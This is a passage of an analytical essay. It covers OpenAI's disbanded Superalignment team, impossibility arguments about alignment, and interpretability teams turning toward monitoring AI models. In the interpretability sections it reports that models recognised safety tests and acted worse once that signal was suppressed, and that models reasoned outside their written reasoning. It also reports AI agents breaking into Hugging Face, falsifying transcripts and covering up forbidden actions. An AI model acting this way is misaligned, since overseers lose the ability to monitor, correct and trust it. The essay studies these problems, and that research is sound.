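OpenAI aligned ChatGPT largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This stops working when people can't tell which answer is better, for example when each is a million lines of complicated code. The team planned to get around the problem in stages.

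1. Train an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, using other AI systems to help people judge its work.
2. Search the result for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal workings.
3. Test those checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.
4. Run the automated researcher on a large scale to align a more capable successor, and repeat.

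In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said he wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building it a year later. If AI had advanced as expected and the team had still failed by 2027, he said, "we have to tell the public".

OpenAI also said that success would include producing "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". Letting outsiders judge was sensible because, as Leike told Filan, people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe. But OpenAI didn't specify which experts had to agree, or how many, and Leike acknowledged that experts disagreed even about the most promising directions.

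Filan objected that the plan might be circular. An AI system that could make original discoveries about alignment would have to be creative, good at planning and knowledgeable about how AI goes wrong, and those abilities would also make it dangerous. If OpenAI could already make such a system trustworthy, the system might have little left to solve. Leike replied that nobody yet knew which abilities would arrive first. He added that the system could do small, separate tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, without pursuing long-term goals. That might make it less capable, but it only had to be useful to OpenAI and didn't have to compete with other products.

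Making an automated researcher capable enough to help might therefore conflict with making it safe enough to trust, as the armour conflicted with the weight limit in Future Combat Systems. The Army's engineers could estimate a vehicle's weight and look up what a C-130 could carry, but OpenAI had no comparable figures for a system that didn't exist yet. It had tried GPT-4, its best model at the time, on alignment research and found it not very useful.

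### Ten months of work

The team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), in December 2023. The researchers couldn't study people supervising superintelligence, so they studied a weak AI model supervising a strong one. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples (some of them wrongly), and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models' scores the larger one recovered. Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large one would score 90% if trained on correct answers. If the large model scores 75% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap.

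GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when training also encouraged it to be confident even where it disagreed with its supervisor. The results were much worse on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer.

Burns and colleagues worried that future models might be much better at imitating their supervisors' mistakes. They tested an extreme case by adding the weak model's answer to every question, so that the strong model could copy it. The share recovered with the confidence method fell from about 80% to about 5%. The paper made progress on a well-defined part of the problem, and the researchers were candid about how much remained. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), published the same day as the paper, announced $10 million in grants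 for outside researchers.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the rest of their team, about 25 people, to other teams. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike's statement that a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about priorities had reached "a breaking point". Sutskever made no such complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Fortune (2024) reported that at least three more of the people who wrote the paper had left by August.

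*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never received anything close to the promised share, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. Most said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the shortage had existed from the start.

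A source also said that OpenAI had never explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the total coming in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and said that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. Neither side called the original objective incoherent, or even too hard. The team worked for ten months with little of the promised computing power, so its results are poor evidence of whether the objective was incoherent or too hard.

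### Can anyone "solve" alignment?

*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no team could have succeeded, because alignment isn't the kind of thing that has a solution. AI could follow the wishes of its users, owners, developers or a democratic majority, or it could follow some objective morality, and these often conflict. If people asked a superintelligence to discover the true morality, they couldn't check the answer unless they already trusted the system. People and AI will also keep changing. The essay compares alignment to a marriage or an economy, which people never finish maintaining.

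A commenter replied that a system good at managing and renegotiating such relationships would itself be the solution. This is a good answer to the point about change, because an objective can require constant maintenance and still have a success criterion. An engineer can design a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees as the weather changes, and can test whether it works. But the reply doesn't address conflicting goals, since a thermostat can't help two people who want different temperatures. The commenter also thought that such a system would have to "win" against competing systems and people, which many consider too dangerous to aim for.

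Leike had separated the team's job, which was to align one AI system to "one set of human values", from the problem of choosing those values. Burns and colleagues likewise assumed that they could make an automated researcher safe enough to avoid catastrophe before anyone had settled how to combine people's values. So the essay's point about conflicting values applies to a larger goal than the team's.

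Some researchers go further and think choosing values is the smaller part of the problem. They expect the first very capable AI systems to be tangles of conflicting mechanisms with no clear goal, and think the larger part is getting such a system to pursue any chosen goal reliably. Their example is a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. People don't need to agree about ethics to recognize a diamond, but nobody knows how to build the machine. Training a system to care a little about diamonds in some situations would not be enough.

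That makes reliable aiming a hard objective rather than an incoherent one. But how to aim may depend partly on the choice of goal. A training method that works for diamonds might fail for honesty or for respecting people's choices, so researchers may need to know roughly which goal they want before they can develop the method.

Part of the dispute comes from the word itself. People use "alignment" for at least six problems:

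- preventing AI agents from taking control
- understanding how AI systems reach their outputs
- getting AI to carry out tasks as specified
- preserving people's ability to make their own decisions
- teaching AI agents what people value
- making the long-term effects of AI on society good

Solving one of these doesn't solve the others. An agent could learn exactly what people value without acting on it, and a chatbot that follows every instruction could help someone do great harm. A company can therefore report better instruction-following as progress on alignment, while a critic worried about AI taking control sees no progress. The Human Brain Project's managers could similarly point to whichever of their goals was going well. Broad labels like "medicine" are still useful, but people don't set deadlines for solving everything they cover.

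### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of several reasonable demands. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the theorem's conditions.

1. The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
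2. The group's ranking covers every option and has no cycles.
3. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
4. The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people compare those two.

Any rule that meets all four makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example in which 23 voters rank three possible answers from a chatbot.

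| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known voting rules produce three different winners from the same rankings. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the answers two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), which is a cycle. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins.

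RLHF already uses one of these rules implicitly. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the best solution to its standard training objective gives the same ranking as the Borda count. The Borda count breaks the fourth condition, since it ranks C above B when A is an option, but B beats C by 13 to 10 if a developer removes A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that when developers pool ratings from unrepresentative contractors, the result doesn't reflect society's preferences. It lists methods that make the voting rule more explicit, though some are not yet settled practice.

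*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) argues that "universal" alignment through RLHF is impossible, relying mainly on a theorem by Amartya Sen. The theorem shows that no rule can always respect two people's private choices and also respect every unanimous preference. In Sen's example, a prude and a libertine are deciding who should read a racy novel. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each decides only whether to read it themselves, the libertine reads it and the prude doesn't, yet both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

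Mishra adapts this to two people rating statements about a political party, but the rankings in that version don't conflict. When both private choices count, the winning statement is one rater's favourite, so the raters can't both prefer another. Sen's theorem still holds, and it rules out a single model that always satisfies everybody in this sense. Mishra accepts that developers can align separate models with particular groups or preferences.

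Much also remains possible under Arrow's theorem. Parliaments are subject to it, for example, and still pass laws. Conitzer and colleagues recommend weakening the fourth condition. Designers can also ask how strongly people feel, since the theorem covers only rankings, or have a chatbot present several views on a disputed question. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes rules that, in a restricted setting, let nobody gain by misreporting their preferences. One such rule is to follow the wishes of a person chosen at random. When there are only two options, such as allowing or forbidding an AI system to resist shutdown, majority rule meets all four of Arrow's conditions.

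### What undecidability rules out

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a different impossibility argument. It uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs, to argue that no verifier can correctly label every possible program "aligned" or "misaligned", even if aligned behaviour has been defined exactly.

1. An adversary writes a program that runs a copy of the verifier on the program's own code.
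2. If the verifier answers "aligned", the program does something misaligned.
3. If it answers "misaligned", the program does only aligned things.
4. The verifier is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

The theorem rules out a verifier that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong. A company could instead use a verifier that sometimes answers "don't know", and refuse to release any system that gets that answer. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems out of parts they have already proved safe. They also describe a filter that checks each model output and replaces any bad one with an approved default. The filter works for any model that is certain to finish running, but somebody first has to write the program that judges the outputs. The theorem assumes the exact definition of aligned behaviour that this program requires, but nobody has such a definition.

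A neural network that runs for a fixed number of steps can in principle be checked by trying every input. But inputs of just 100 bits have 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, but argues that this isn't enough for a system that rewrites itself. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. A second AI couldn't solve this by supervising the first, because any adequate supervisor would be just as general and would need a supervisor too. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no system can be both fully general and permanently certified as safe.

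This result also covers every possible system and every possible change. Developers could allow only changes that are proven safe, and accept that they would reject some harmless ones. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts such restrictions as a sacrifice, but doesn't show that the sacrifice would be large. The argument about supervisors is less convincing. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a program could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without being able to find it. But a checker needs an exact statement to check, and nobody has written one for superintelligence. None of this conflicts with OpenAI's success criterion, which required convincing evidence, not a universal verifier.

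### A narrower definition of a solution

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a definition that avoids most of these objections. People have solved the problem if they have built superintelligent agents, can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities, and have access to the main benefits of superintelligence. They must also have avoided "loss of control", in which AI systems that act against their users' and designers' intentions become the dominant powers on Earth.

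Carlsmith doesn't require the agents to share human values completely, or the methods to work for every more powerful system or keep people safe forever. Carlsmith argues that people with safe superintelligent help could use it to work on these stricter goals, and don't need to settle the whole future in advance. This also answers much of the case against "solving" alignment, since nobody has to choose a final set of values.

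Carlsmith acknowledges one weakness in the definition, which is that a company could solve alignment in this sense shortly before a careless rival's system took over. Unlike the Army, which kept its official weight limit while relaxing the rules around it, Carlsmith lists the standards the definition drops, so readers can decide whether they needed them.

Some terms are vague, including "main benefits" and what a designer "intended". Carlsmith answers that a real loss of control would be obvious, so unclear cases usually matter less. That is plausible for recognizing failure, but a company has to recognize success before it gives a system much power, and a deceptive system could look safe until it has that power. Leike told Filan that one of the greatest worries was not knowing how aligned a system was while commercial pressure to release it grew.

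### Which versions are coherent?

| Version of the goal | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Do what every person wants, even when their wishes conflict | Incoherent | No outcome satisfies everybody |
| Combine any set of rankings while meeting all of Arrow's conditions, without a dictator | Incoherent | Arrow's theorem |
| Decide correctly whether any possible program is aligned | Incoherent | Rice's theorem |
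| Align AI with "humanity", with no rule for settling disagreements | Undefined | Nobody could say whether a given result counted |
| Make a system reliably pursue one chosen, well-specified goal | Hard | No theorem forbids it, and nobody knows how |
| Solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense | Hard | Failure would be recognizable, though some terms are vague |

OpenAI's objective was hard but coherent if we accept Leike's restriction to one system and one set of values. Its success criterion was partly undefined, because OpenAI never said whose agreement would be enough. Whether an automated researcher could be both capable and trustworthy was a question for experiments, and the team had planned to know by mid-2025 whether its techniques were good enough to try.

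## The attempt to explain neural networks completely

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs, in terms of parts and steps that a person can follow. Its most ambitious goal is to explain whole networks. If that worked, a company could inspect an AI system's inner workings before giving it power, instead of relying on good behaviour that a deceptive system could fake. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete explanation as its main aim in 2025, and Anthropic's team did so over the following year. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere still pursue that goal.

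A language model gets its rules from training rather than from programmers. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. As the model reads a passage, it represents each word as a long list of other numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network updates using the weights. Researchers can copy all these numbers exactly, which neuroscientists can't do for a brain, but the numbers have no labels. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), quotes a 2021 paper in which Elhage and colleagues compared explaining the network to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

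### Splitting activations into features

The obvious part of a neural network to study is the neuron, a single unit whose activation rises or falls with the input. But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

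The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Two neurons can store three concepts if each concept is a direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two. To read a concept, the network measures how far the activations point in its direction and treats a negative result as zero. If only concept A is present, the result is 1 for A and −½ for B and C, which both become zero. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every result is zero, so this works only if few concepts are present at once.

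A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this overlap.

1. It takes the activations *x* from one layer and calculates the strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on of a large number of "features", most of which should be zero.
2. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, *y*.
3. Training minimizes ‖*x* − *y*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …), which penalizes both a poor reconstruction and the use of many features. If λ is 0.1, a feature of strength 2 adds 0.2 to the penalty, so it is worth using only if it cuts the squared error by more than that.
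4. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most, guess what it represents, and test the guess by changing its strength and watching what the model does.

Researchers can trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. A "circuit" is a group of parts that together produce some behaviour. A complete explanation would cover all of a model's features and circuits and leave out nothing that matters.

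### Why it had to be complete

Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering would explain known safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined something like a very accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He also set a nearer-term goal of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

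Completeness matters most for ruling problems out. A researcher can find a circuit for deceiving users without explaining the rest of the network, but one who has explained 90% of the network and found no such circuit doesn't know whether there is one in the other 10%. In a post quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little".

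### What sparse autoencoders missed

In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which compared sparse autoencoders with a much simpler tool, the linear probe. A probe multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and flags the input if the total is high enough. Researchers choose the numbers by training the probe on labelled examples, in this case harmful and harmless requests to a chatbot.

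If autoencoder features are the concepts a model really uses, a detector built from a few of them should keep working on unfamiliar kinds of harmful request. The linear probe was nearly perfect on unfamiliar requests. A detector using one feature couldn't fit the training examples, and one using about 20 did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information.

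The probe had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples of the concept it was meant to detect, whereas researchers want autoencoders partly to find concepts that nobody has thought to label. Still, a tool that loses information about a concept as important as harmful intent can't be the basis of a complete explanation.

Earlier, in 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the loss more generally. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. That figure is an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't show which abilities were lost. A rare but dangerous behaviour could be missing from the reconstructions with almost no effect on the average. *Open Problems in Mechanistic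 Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organizations, treats such reconstruction errors as an unsolved problem.

These results suggest that the goal is hard. Both tests have a clear standard, and a better tool could meet it.

### Several explanations for one network

Other results raise doubts about what researchers are looking for. For example, the "exclusive or" function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, can be described as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These descriptions agree on every possible input, so nobody could choose between them by watching the outputs.

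Interpretability researchers can also look inside the network, but this can still leave them with many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. In one that had learned exclusive or, they found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a typical circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in more than 500 ways. When they instead started from an algorithm and checked whether changing the network's activations had the effects it predicted, several algorithms passed.

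*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) connects this to false discoveries. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The usual analysis found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Similarly, sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives.

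If 85 circuits all pass every agreed test, larger autoencoders would not settle which one is right. Success at "find the explanation of this network" is therefore undefined until somebody adds a criterion for choosing among them. The goal "find an explanation that predicts what this network will do" does not have this problem, because several explanations can meet it, just as a theorem can have several proofs.

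For safety, it matters whether the rival explanations agree on whether a model is dangerous. Suppose one explanation includes a part that detects when the model is being tested, and another treats the same activity as noise. If both fit all the evidence, researchers can't tell whether the model behaves well only during tests. Nobody knows how often this would happen in a large model. A large model has more behaviour for an explanation to match, which should rule out some candidates, but it also has more parts that could be used to build explanations.

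Even with an agreed set of features, researchers have to decide what an explanation may leave out. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies weights that exist only because features share limited space. These weights can be large and look important, yet do nothing useful or make the model slightly worse. Turner and colleagues want to identify and remove them so that the remaining weights show the circuits the model uses. The goal is sensible, but their earlier work gave more than one definition of interference, and a "complete" explanation means something different under each.

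### Google DeepMind turns to measurable problems

Google DeepMind's team cut back basic research on sparse autoencoders after its negative results. In a July 2025 interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said that full understanding "hasn't really panned out", because models are too complex for researchers to offer the robust guarantees some people want. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarized the more modest hope as detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, and filling the gaps with other safety methods.

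The team announced its wider change of course on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems on the way to safe advanced AI. Existing techniques did poorly when large models acted as agents and reasoned at length, which was the behaviour that now mattered most.

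Nanda and colleagues now measure progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models as stand-ins for future safety problems. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning, probing it, or "steering" it by adding a chosen direction to its activations. They suggest inventing something more complicated only when these fail.

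In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized that it was in a safety test, which made its good results hard to trust. Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals associated with being tested, and in some tests the model then behaved worse. They learned something important about the model without explaining most of how it works.

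Google DeepMind kept doing exploratory research, with a time limit and a final proxy task to check whether the findings were useful. It also kept autoencoders as one tool among several. It became less ambitious and made more modest claims. According to Henry, Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but thinks the research would justify the investment if it helped with the systems that come before it.

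A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Even after inventing mechanics, Newton could not have said how it would change the world. The objection is a fair warning against judging all research by proxy tasks, but people could also use it to excuse any project that has no results. The time limit seems a reasonable compromise, though an idea as large as Newton's would probably take longer to develop than the limit allows.

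### Anthropic turns to monitoring

A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to get, while the need for partial answers had grown.

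Companies often monitor AI agents by reading their written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why.

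*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes one such investigation that had little evidence to work with. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, investigators from the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations.

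One of Anthropic's newer tools translates activations directly into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to recover the activation from that description alone. The training aims to make the recovered activation as accurate as possible. A sparse autoencoder also learns to reconstruct activations, but through a long list of features that somebody must then interpret.

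This training doesn't reward a description for being true, so the two copies could develop a private code in which ordinary words carry hidden meanings. But the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main case studies by independent methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it.

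Success in such investigations is a new proxy measure, closer to what a safety team needs than reconstruction error. But yogesh objects in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that the text generator can invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for. On this view, researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the measure. The choice isn't quite so stark, since independent checks can catch some inventions. Still, each description shows what the model may be representing and little about how it arrived at that representation. Lindsey writes that such tools support monitors Anthropic already runs, though they are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

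The team also continued its basic research on how models think and generalize. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* was still reporting work on sparse autoencoders in June 2026. In the October edition, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved method for reading out the concepts a model represents halfway through its calculations.

### Gao's case for full understanding

In December 2025, Leo Gao, who had led the GPT-4 autoencoder work, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. A programmer may do this for hours and form a misleading picture, while a debugger, which shows the program's state directly, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that understanding should stay useful longer than a measure that happens to work on current models,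 because researchers who know why a safety method works have some warning of when it will stop working.

Gao admits that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but argues that the field can measure progress without it.

- **Feature quality.** Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to predict the feature's activations, and substitute the predictions into the model. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.
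- **Circuit faithfulness.** Researchers replace everything that the explanation says is irrelevant with activations from other inputs. If the circuit is the whole story, the behaviour should survive.

All existing methods score zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to tighten them. Tightening the tests is a good answer to the charge that success is undefined. Méloux's 85 circuits all passed the tests applied to them, and some might fail stricter ones. But more than one explanation may still pass a stricter test, and Gao doesn't say which should then count as the right one.

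Gao's best evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model chooses the right name to finish a sentence. Their circuit had over two dozen "attention heads", components that move information between words, with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 in all. With OpenAI's newer method, researchers can explain behaviour of similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the method involves training new models with few connections, and Gao only guesses that researchers could extend it to existing models. The next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model.

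One commenter asked what full understanding would mean. If a single person must be able to answer any question about a model unaided, the goal looks unattainable. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years, and much of what a model stores is separate facts that can't be condensed. Letting the person look up only the details relevant to each question would not make their answers certain, because they would still have to check that nothing in the rest of the network overturns them.

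The remaining option is an answer that is well supported but not certain. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this option, but networks behave in ways that complicate it, such as compensating when researchers disable a part. The commenter also asked how this option would differ from the pragmatic approach.

In effect, the objection is that no explanation of a large model can be complete, certain, and small enough for one person to hold in mind. Gao can drop the last requirement and let a computer check an explanation that nobody has read in full. But the computer would need an exact statement to check, and nobody has one for a question like "is this model deceptive?"

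Another commenter suggested that every small region of a model's inputs might have a good explanation even if no single explanation covers them all. Similarly, an atlas can cover the whole Earth, although no single flat map can do so without a tear or distortion. If networks are like this, one complete explanation would be the wrong goal, and a collection of overlapping explanations might be the right one. Safety researchers would then have to worry about inputs that none of the explanations cover.

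A supporter of Gao's position gave a different reason to continue. When developers use a detector to decide which models or training methods to keep, they favour models whose bad behaviour the detector misses. Deeper understanding might postpone this by letting developers correct the cause of the behaviour. The supporter thought both camps would largely agree on how promising current methods are, and would differ mainly on whether the work could succeed in time. "Promising" here meant that a method could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI.

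### Were the neurons readable all along?

Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the early evidence for superposition, now thinks researchers misread it. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that neurons seemed hard to interpret mostly because of flaws in one early image model and weak tools. When Cammarata retrained that model with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and data the same, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

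Cammarata finds that neurons in language models that seem to have unrelated jobs usually started with one job and expanded into neighbouring ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, now suggest that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and depend on the threshold for what counts as a "job".

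A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are also sparse and predictable. According to testingthewaters, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised the prediction error by only 2.9%.

If these results hold up, sparse autoencoders were partly a detour, and their failures are poor evidence against complete explanation. Goodfire has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with the company and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Readable neurons are also only a start, because a person could understand every neuron and still not understand what the network as a whole can do.

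### A judgment about difficulty and time

Neither team called complete explanation incoherent when it changed course. Nanda judged complete explanation too hard to achieve for it to provide the guarantees people wanted. Lindsey also cited difficulty but put more weight on time, because Anthropic already needed to monitor and investigate its models. The arguments that the goal is incoherent came mostly from others. They apply to finding a unique explanation, or one that a single person can hold in mind, rather than to everything the field hoped to learn.

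Neither decision followed from a published stopping rule. Google DeepMind ran its test on harmful requests to see whether autoencoders were worth more effort, but it didn't announce in advance what score would end the work, and it weighed the result alongside other groups' findings. Anthropic changed its priorities over about a year as incidents and better tools accumulated. Both teams said openly that they had moved away from the older aim, so outsiders can still ask whether it was attainable.

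Amodei's target of detecting "most model problems" by 2027 still stands after the change, and it never required a complete explanation. The target is hard to check because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can calculate the share they detect only for models in which they planted the problems themselves.

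## Which signals separate productive persistence from entrenchment

Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their interpretability goals without anyone cancelling their work. The US Army kept its 19-ton limit until the Defense Secretary cancelled the vehicles. Livermore kept trying for ignition for ten years after its deadline and eventually achieved it. Funders want to tell such cases apart while the work is under way, so this section examines which signs were visible at the time and whether they would have misled people.

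### The cases compared

The table covers seven possible signals, plus the two complaints critics usually make first, about cost and delay. NIF and LIGO have separate columns because they differ on some points. The MIRI column describes the research its leaders gave up in 2020.

| | Future Combat Systems | Nuclear aircraft | Human Brain Project | NIF | LIGO | MIRI | OpenAI's Superalignment | Complete interpretability |
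|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cancelled | Cancelled | Goal changed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Stopped | Disbanded | No longer main aim |
| Success criterion written first | Yes | Yes, but often replaced | No | Yes | Yes | None published | Partly | No |
| Measured distance with known causes | Yes | Partly | No | From 2012 | Yes, for sensitivity | None published | No | Partly |
| Order for giving up requirements | Partly | No | No | None known | None known | None published | No | No |
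| Expert warnings changed the plan | Seldom | Often | After a revolt | After 2012 | No | Leaders' own doubts did | Unclear | Teams' own results did |
| Content cut, promise kept | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Arguably | No |
| Stated reasons for continuing | Forward | Forward | Forward | Forward | Forward | Stopped | Stopped | Forward |
| Someone else could end it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leaders ended it | Yes | Team leaders changed it |
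| Late or over budget | Both | Late | Neither | Both | 13 years to first detection | Judged too slow | Closed before first target | No deadline |

Only the five older programmes can test a signal, because people persisted with them long enough to see the results. NIF and LIGO were cases of productive persistence. The Army's weight limit is the clearest case of entrenchment, and the nuclear aircraft comes close. The Human Brain Project's leaders kept their first goal until outsiders forced a change. The three AI efforts ended or changed course too early to show whether persisting would have been right.

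### Late and over budget

Delays and cost overruns don't reliably show which projects to cancel. Cancelling every late and expensive project would have closed NIF, which cost about three times its original estimate. The same rule would have given less reason to close the Human Brain Project, which cost well under the promised €1 billion and ended on schedule, but didn't produce a simulated brain. Cancellation would have been right for Future Combat Systems, whose estimated cost rose by more than half within about a year, partly because the Army added equipment.

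Overruns are also too common to tell a funder much. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) studied 2,062 roads, dams, railways and other large projects in 104 countries. The average project cost 39% more than estimated, and the average dam cost nearly twice its estimate. These projects mostly used familiar technology, so the costs of research projects are probably even harder to estimate.

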